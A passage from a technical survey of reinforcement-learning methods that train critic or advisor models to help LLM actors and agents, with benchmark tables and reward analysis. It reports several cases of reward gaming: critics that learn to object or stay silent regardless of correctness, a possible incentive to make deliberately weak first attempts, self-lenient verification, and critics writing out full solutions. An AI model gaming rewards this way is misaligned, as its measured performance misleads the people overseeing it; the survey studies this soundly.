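w = π(token | question) / π(token | question, critique)

where both probabilities also depend on the text so far, and a cap stops w from becoming too large. Suppose a critique tells an agent to look in the drawer. If the word "drawer" has probability 0.9 with the critique and 0.09 without it, its weight is 0.1. The solver therefore learns least from the words that depended most on the advice. That sounds counterproductive, but removing the weights lowered the average score from 69.8% to 67.8%.

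The table shows accuracy without critiques. Critique-GRPO also learns from critiques, but its critic doesn't improve during training.

| Training | Agent tasks, Qwen3-4B | Agent tasks, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on answers alone | 49.2% | 52.8% | 68.3% |
| Critique-GRPO | 55.9% | 56.6% | 73.3% |
| ICRL | 57.0% | 57.8% | 75.3% |

ICRL beat ordinary GRPO by 5.0 to 7.8 points but Critique-GRPO by only 1.1 to 2.0, so most of its advantage over GRPO seems to come simply from using critiques. In mathematics, 5.1 of the 7.0 points gained over GRPO come from AIME and AMC, which have only 30 and 40 problems.

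It isn't clear that training the critic helped. On the tests used for the 69.8% average, Critique-GRPO averages 68.4%, slightly higher than ICRL's average without its token weights. Lin and colleagues didn't run ICRL with the critic's training switched off, which would have answered the question.

After training, the critic was compared with other critics by pairing each with the same 8-billion-parameter solver. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the trained critic raised success from 90.5% to 95.0%, and an untrained critic four times its size raised it to 94.5%. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the larger critic did better, reaching 80.0% compared with 78.5% for the trained critic. The trained critic's comments were far shorter, averaging 57 tokens on ALFWorld compared with 527 for the larger critic.

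An untrained 8-billion-parameter critic would have been a better baseline. The critic also trains only on failed attempts, so it never has to determine whether an answer needs changing. If the tests also stop at the first success, they rely on the kind of outside signal that Huang and colleagues warned about.

### Does practice at judging improve the answers?

One argument for shared weights is that a model that learns to find errors could also make fewer of them. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training one model to answer questions and to judge its own earlier answers, without revising them. A correct answer received a reward of 1, and a critique received 0.7 if its final verdict was correct. Every version first had the same brief training on critiques written by GPT-5. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B,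 averaged over five mathematics tests.

| Roles trained | Right answers | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41.6% | – |
| Judging only | 48.3% | 73.8% |
| Answering only | 56.7% | – |
| Both | 59.3% | 78.6% |

These are the four systems from the first section, with a single model in both roles and tested on the same questions. Training the model only to judge answers also improved the answers it gave. Training both roles scored 2.6 points higher than training answering alone, and the difference was 2.2 and 2.8 points in smaller models. As in ACC-Collab, the gain from training both roles (17.7 points) was less than the sum of the gains from training each one separately (21.8 points).

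The model trained in both roles used more compute because it had to write critiques as well as answers. The benefit also depended on balancing right and wrong answers. The ordinary method gives the model one of each to judge for every question. When the answers were chosen at random instead, most were wrong, and accuracy was 57.3%, just 0.6 points above training the model only to answer.

*Critique-Coder* (2025) reports a similar pattern for programming. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on a mix of answering and judging scored 59.0% on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than one trained only to answer. A model trained only to judge did worse than one trained only to answer.

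### Shared blind spots and weak first attempts

A model that misunderstands a problem may make the same mistake when it checks its answer. When preparing S²R's training examples, Ma and colleagues compared checks that solved the problem again with checks that examined the answer without re-solving the problem. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, re-solving caught 57% of wrong answers, while examining the answer caught 68%. They chose to examine answers, although this approved fewer right ones (83% against 91%). They suspect that a model re-solving a problem is still influenced by its first solution. Shao and colleagues saw a similar bias when DeepSeek's model graded a proof it had just written.

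Without an answer key, a shared model can also become lenient towards its own answers, as happened in *Soft-SVeRL*. Repeated votes, examples with known verdicts and a penalty against collapse prevented this. The best version reached 75.6% on IFEval, compared with a baseline of 73.9%.

A critic with separate weights can help even if it starts from the same model as the solver. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained a 4-billion-parameter solver until it stopped improving and froze it. A critic from the same starting model then raised the solver's success rate by 13.9 points.

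The other risk is that the model learns to make a weak first attempt because that is easier to improve. With α at 2 in SCoRe, two right answers earn a total of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3. If training credits the first attempt with that total, the model earns more by getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it. MATH500 shows no sign of this, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus. On HumanEval, first-attempt accuracy was two problems lower than before training, which could easily be chance. PAG removes the incentive by crediting each answer only with its own reward.

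A poor prompt can produce the same illusion without any training. Huang and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a model had to write text containing a given list of concepts. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirements fully in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8% and revision lowered it to 75.1%. The gain between attempts is therefore a poor measure of success, and a better test compares final accuracy with that of a model trained and prompted to get the answer right the first time.

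### One model or two?

*UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training teams of models, supports shared, partly shared and separate weights, and notes that full separation allows the most specialisation but needs more memory and compute. Sharing weights reduces what has to be stored and trained, but it doesn't shorten the exchange, because the model still has to write the checks and revisions.

None of the self-correction methods above was compared with a two-model version. For an actor and a critic, the closest comparison is DPSDP's. Two models did clearly better than one on MATH 500, but they had twice as many parameters to train.

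*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) ran a similar test without a critic, in which one role searches for information and the other writes the answer. Both roles used Qwen3-8B with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model. A shared adapter did slightly better early in training, perhaps because each role benefited from the other's training. Separate adapters then overtook it, and their lead kept growing. But these scores were on training questions, and two adapters again have more trainable weights than one.

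A fair test would have to match the number of trainable weights, the compute and the updates per role. Matching the weights alone would not be enough because, as *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) points out, under a common training setup a role that produces more samples also gets more updates to its adapter. No comparison described here matches all three for an actor and a critic.

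## Training the critic alone, and advising agents on long tasks

A developer can train only the critic. The critic then works with an actor that doesn't change during training, and the actor keeps all its existing abilities. If there is an answer key, the developer can reward the critic for judging the actor's answer correctly (a judging reward) or for giving advice that leads to a correct revision (a revision reward). Either reward has drawbacks when used alone.

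### What each reward misses

A reward for correct verdicts does not encourage the critic to write useful advice. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first trained critics to imitate about 10,000 critiques from a larger model, keeping only critiques with correct verdicts. They tested one critic on answers to AIME 2025 problems from a 14-billion-parameter model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The share of correct verdicts rose from 71.5% to 78.9%, but the accuracy of the revised answers fell from 52.1% to 51.4%. The critics often reached the right verdict through bad reasoning, and their advice was vague or restated the problem.

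A revision reward has a different weakness. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried three versions of it on grade-school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| First answer | Revision | Success reward | Improvement reward | Repair-weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

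The success and improvement rewards made the critic too cautious. The actor abandoned fewer right answers but repaired hardly any more wrong ones. These two rewards differ only by a constant for critiques of the same answer, so their similar effects aren't surprising. The repair-weighted reward made the critic too aggressive. The actor repaired more wrong answers but didn't abandon meaningfully fewer right ones.

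A simple calculation suggests why. The actor was right about 66% of the time. Suppose the critic can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and an objection leads the actor to repair 30% of wrong answers and abandon 20% of right ones. Objecting to everything then changes the average success reward by 0.34 × 0.3 − 0.66 × 0.2 = −0.03, so the critic learns not to object. Under the repair-weighted reward, abandoning a right answer counts only a fifth as much and the total becomes +0.08, so the critic learns to object. In both cases the critic can increase its reward without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

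A revision reward can still produce a useful critic. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already used one for code in CTRL, the method introduced in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. Their critic first learned to imitate critiques written with access to test results, then trained with GRPO, earning reward when a fixed actor's revised program passed every test. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the actor solved 7.9% on the first attempt, 11.8% after one critique and 15.2% after three. Compared with imitation alone, reinforcement learning raised repairs from 3.5% to 4.7% of problems and cut capitulations from 3.0% to 0.9%. The critic's overall score for judging programs rose only slightly, from 68.6 to 69.1.

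### Combining the two rewards

Critique-RL starts with the judging reward. In its second stage it adds the revision reward, keeps the judging reward at a lower weight and penalises the critic for drifting from its first-stage version. The actor stays fixed throughout, although it had already learned from about 22,000 solutions and 12,000 revisions, so it wasn't an off-the-shelf model. These are the results on MATH with the 3-billion-parameter model:

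| Critic | Accuracy after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Revision reward only (CTRL's method) | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Judging reward only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Both stages, no judging terms in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Full method | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Either reward alone brought the actor to about 46%, and combining them added roughly 2.5 points. Some of that gain may come from longer training, since a second pass through both stages raised accuracy to 51.0%. The largest gain came from the critic trained only by imitation, and part of it may come from having a second attempt.

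RefCritic uses a similar sequence. Its reward is

R = J + λ · V

where J is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and V is the share of eight revisions that turn out right. V counts only when the first answer was wrong and the critic rejected it. Tang and colleagues trained with λ at 0 for 600 steps, which avoids the cost of generating revisions, and then with λ at 1 for 300. The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy after revision.

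| Critic's training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Imitation | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then judging reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Then more judging reward | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Or then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where the revision reward adds 1.3 to 2.1 points. Most of the improvement came from practice at judging. This seems to conflict with the preliminary test, but reinforcement learning also lengthened this critic's output from about 500 tokens to 3,500, so it was evidently working through the problems in much more depth. For the model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, adding the revision reward raised the AIME 2025 score by 1.2 points and slightly lowered the other two scores.

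These gains are much larger than the half point that critic training added in SEPAL. Xi and colleagues found that training the critic beat training the actor. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, the actor scored 45.7% alone, 49.8% after reinforcement learning on its answers, 56.5% after SCoRe, and 58.4% when it was kept fixed and paired with a trained critic. A vote over 12 answers from the actor trained by reinforcement learning reached 56.8%, so the extra text doesn't explain the critic's lead. But the actor baselines look weak, since a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters in PAG scored 61.6% on a 500-problem subset of MATH after ordinary training on single attempts.

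### Advice in the middle of a task

The critics above review a finished answer. An agent that searches for information or moves through a simulated house may take dozens of steps, and advice could help it before it commits to a mistake. Caddie, a method from Polezhaev and colleagues, trains a critic to give this kind of advice.

During training, a frozen agent works until a randomly chosen step, normally one of the first ten. The critic reads everything that has happened so far and writes 16 alternative pieces of advice. The agent continues from that step once with each piece, which earns a reward of 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. A variant of GRPO then compares the 16 rewards. Nobody has to label individual steps or write example critiques.

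A single continuation gives a noisy reward. Running five continuations for each piece of advice smoothed the training curve but led to similar final results, so the researchers used one.

After training, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task. It is hard to pick the best step for advice in advance. When one critic always gave advice at step 3, the agent succeeded 17.8% of the time, compared with 30.9% when the advice came at step 4. A fixed step sometimes worked better than letting the agent choose, but the best step differed between agents.

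The main experiments used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B as both agent and critic, with a separate critic for each of three settings. In the first two, the agent answered MuSiQue questions, which require combining two to four facts, by searching either 20 supplied passages or Wikipedia. In the third, it performed ALFWorld's household tasks.

| Critic | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
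|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| Untrained Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

The untrained Qwen3-4B critic is the best control because it gives the agent the same chance to ask for help. Training the critic added 23.6 points with supplied passages and 29.5 in ALFWorld. It added only 5.1 with Wikipedia, where the trained critic's lead over Kimi K3 is within the margin of error.

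### Before or after the agent learns

The 13.9-point gain mentioned in the previous section comes from a fuller comparison, on MuSiQue with supplied passages:

| Agent | Critic | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 21.6% |
| Untrained | Trained with the untrained agent | 46.9% |
| Trained | None | 49.7% |
| Trained | Trained with the untrained agent | 51.7% |
| Trained | Trained with the trained agent | 63.6% |

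The pair in the fourth row trained separately, like the fifth system in the first section, and hardly improves on the trained agent alone. A critic that learned from the trained agent's remaining mistakes helped far more, even though the agent never learned from the critic. So the critic had to learn from its own partner's mistakes, but the two didn't have to learn at the same time. With Wikipedia, the critic trained with the untrained agent did better, at 24.4% against 23.4% for the other critic, which had practised only on supplied passages. Polezhaev and colleagues leave joint training to future work, so nobody knows whether it would beat 63.6%.

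### Advising unfamiliar agents

The critics trained with Qwen3-4B also helped three other agents, with no further training.

| Agent | Supplied passages, alone | With critic | Wikipedia, alone | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 41.6% | 19.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 55.9% | 26.7% | 27.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 51.0% | 20.1% | 26.3% |

When passages were supplied, the critic helped these unfamiliar agents more than it helped the trained version of its own partner. The unfamiliar agents may still have made the kinds of mistakes that the trained agent had learned to avoid. In Kim and colleagues' writing experiments, by contrast, critics trained with other writers were less useful than an untrained critic.

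The scoring may exaggerate the benefit. An answer must match a reference answer almost exactly, and when passages are supplied, the agent must also have searched at least three times. A critic can learn to steer any agent to meet these rules. Without a critic, Kimi K3 scored lower than a much smaller Qwen model, which suggests that these rules affect the scores.

This is probably not the whole explanation, because the critic trained with Wikipedia also helped on other tasks. It raised average success for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.8-27B on web research and on customer service for a shop and an airline. Qwen3.8-27B's success on the shop tasks rose from 50.3% to 58.1%. These test sets are small, with 20 to 64 tasks each, and the reported errors measure only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks.

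In one research task, the agent had already found the paper it was looking for. An untrained critic advised it to check an author's affiliation, and the agent spent the rest of its budget on that. The trained critic advised it to submit the title. On these tasks, the smaller agent gained most from advice on what to search for, and the larger one from advice to stop searching.

Telling an agent to submit a particular title is close to doing the task for it. Polezhaev and colleagues found that, after a few hundred training steps on mathematics problems, the critic increasingly wrote out full solutions for the actor to copy. The reward encourages this because the critic earns the maximum when its solution is correct and the actor always copies it. Such a critic acts as a second solver, and what it has learned may not transfer to other tasks. RefCritic and Critique-RL also train on mathematics,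 so some of their gains could also come from critics supplying solutions, although Tang and colleagues filtered their imitation data to remove critiques that risked giving away the answer.

### CGI: teaching the actor to use advice

Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Lighthouse of Language*, trained both an actor and a critic using a method called Critique-Guided Improvement (CGI). Both models are Llama-3-8B. At every step, the actor proposes several actions, the critic grades each one and suggests changes, and the actor then decides what to do. The critic learns by imitating critiques that GPT-4 wrote while looking at an expert's solution, and then stays fixed. The actor trains for three rounds on its own successful runs, including examples of how it responded to critiques.

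The table gives average scores on online shopping, science experiments and crafting items in a Minecraft-like game.

| Actor's training | No critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 61.4% |
| Imitating experts | 51.7% | 62.2% |
| Own successful runs, without critiques | 58.2% | – |
| CGI | – | 74.2% |

Training both roles beat training either one alone by at least 12.8 points. The scores for the science tasks may be inflated because Yang and colleagues drew their training simulations from the science benchmark's test set, and some could overlap with the 200 tasks used for evaluation.

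In an ablation after the first round, the researchers removed the examples of acting on critiques from the actor's training data. The average score fell from 68.50% to 50.37%, with a loss of 26.9 points on the science tasks but only 5.4 on shopping. The untrained actor scored 61.4% with the same critic, so it could already use advice quite well. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have weakened that ability, and the examples preserved it. The actor that imitated experts shows the same pattern, since the critic added 10.5 points to its score, compared with 48.8 for the untrained actor.

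Caddie's trained agent gained 13.9 points from advice without any such examples. Its critic had learned which advice that agent would act on, whereas CGI's critic had only imitated GPT-4. Adapting the critic to the agent may therefore also solve this problem, although the two experiments used different tasks.

### ECHO: updating the critic as the agent learns

In ECHO, the method behind the experiments on stale feedback in the first section, Li and colleagues update the critic and the agent on every batch. After each attempt the critic sees the official score and writes eight critiques. The agent then starts the task again with each one. If the score goes from s₀ to s₁, the critic's reward is

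ln[ (1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁) ]

All eight critiques share the same s₀, so GRPO's subtraction of the group mean cancels it. The reward's remaining effect is to give extra weight to differences near the top of the scale. The gap between final scores of 0.90 and 0.95 counts 5.6 times as much as the gap between 0.10 and 0.15. Replacing this reward with the plain change in score lowered the shopping result from 90.0 to 86.7 and the science result from 82.9 to 78.6.

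The critiques became more specific as the agent improved. On the shopping tasks, the share that gave only general guidance fell from 62% to 9%, and the share that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%.

The frozen critic in the first section, which on some tasks was worse than having no critic, had apparently received no training. That comparison therefore doesn't show how ECHO performs against a critic that is trained first and then frozen.

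Li and colleagues also tested RCO, a method that trains only the critic. It averaged 20.2 across the four kinds of task, compared with 7.8 for the untrained agent, 70.6 for plain GRPO and 77.9 for ECHO. This is weak evidence against training the critic alone, because the untrained agent was very weak. It succeeded at only 0.3% of household tasks, whereas the same Qwen model succeeded at 23.8% in the setup of Polezhaev and colleagues. A critic rewarded for the agent's success gets little training signal when the agent almost never succeeds.

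### When to leave the actor alone

Sometimes a developer can't train the actor because the company that owns it keeps its weights private. The method in *How to Train Your Advisor (2025)* only requires sending the actor text and reading its replies. A developer can train the advisor with a cheap actor and then use it with an expensive one.

Training only the critic also makes sense when one critic has to serve several actors, and Caddie's results support this. However, the developer will probably have to retrain the critic after a major update to an actor. On the supplied passages, the critic trained with the original agent added only 2.0 points to the score of the trained version of that agent.

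Training the critic alone also makes sense when a developer has already tested an actor thoroughly and can't risk changing it. In Wu and colleagues' household experiments, long alternating training badly damaged the task model. A faulty critic is easier to deal with, since the developer can switch it off and still have the original actor. Until then, though, its bad advice can do harm. The Caddie critic trained on supplied passages lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success on web research from 48.8% to 44.5%, so each new combination of critic, actor and task needs its own test.
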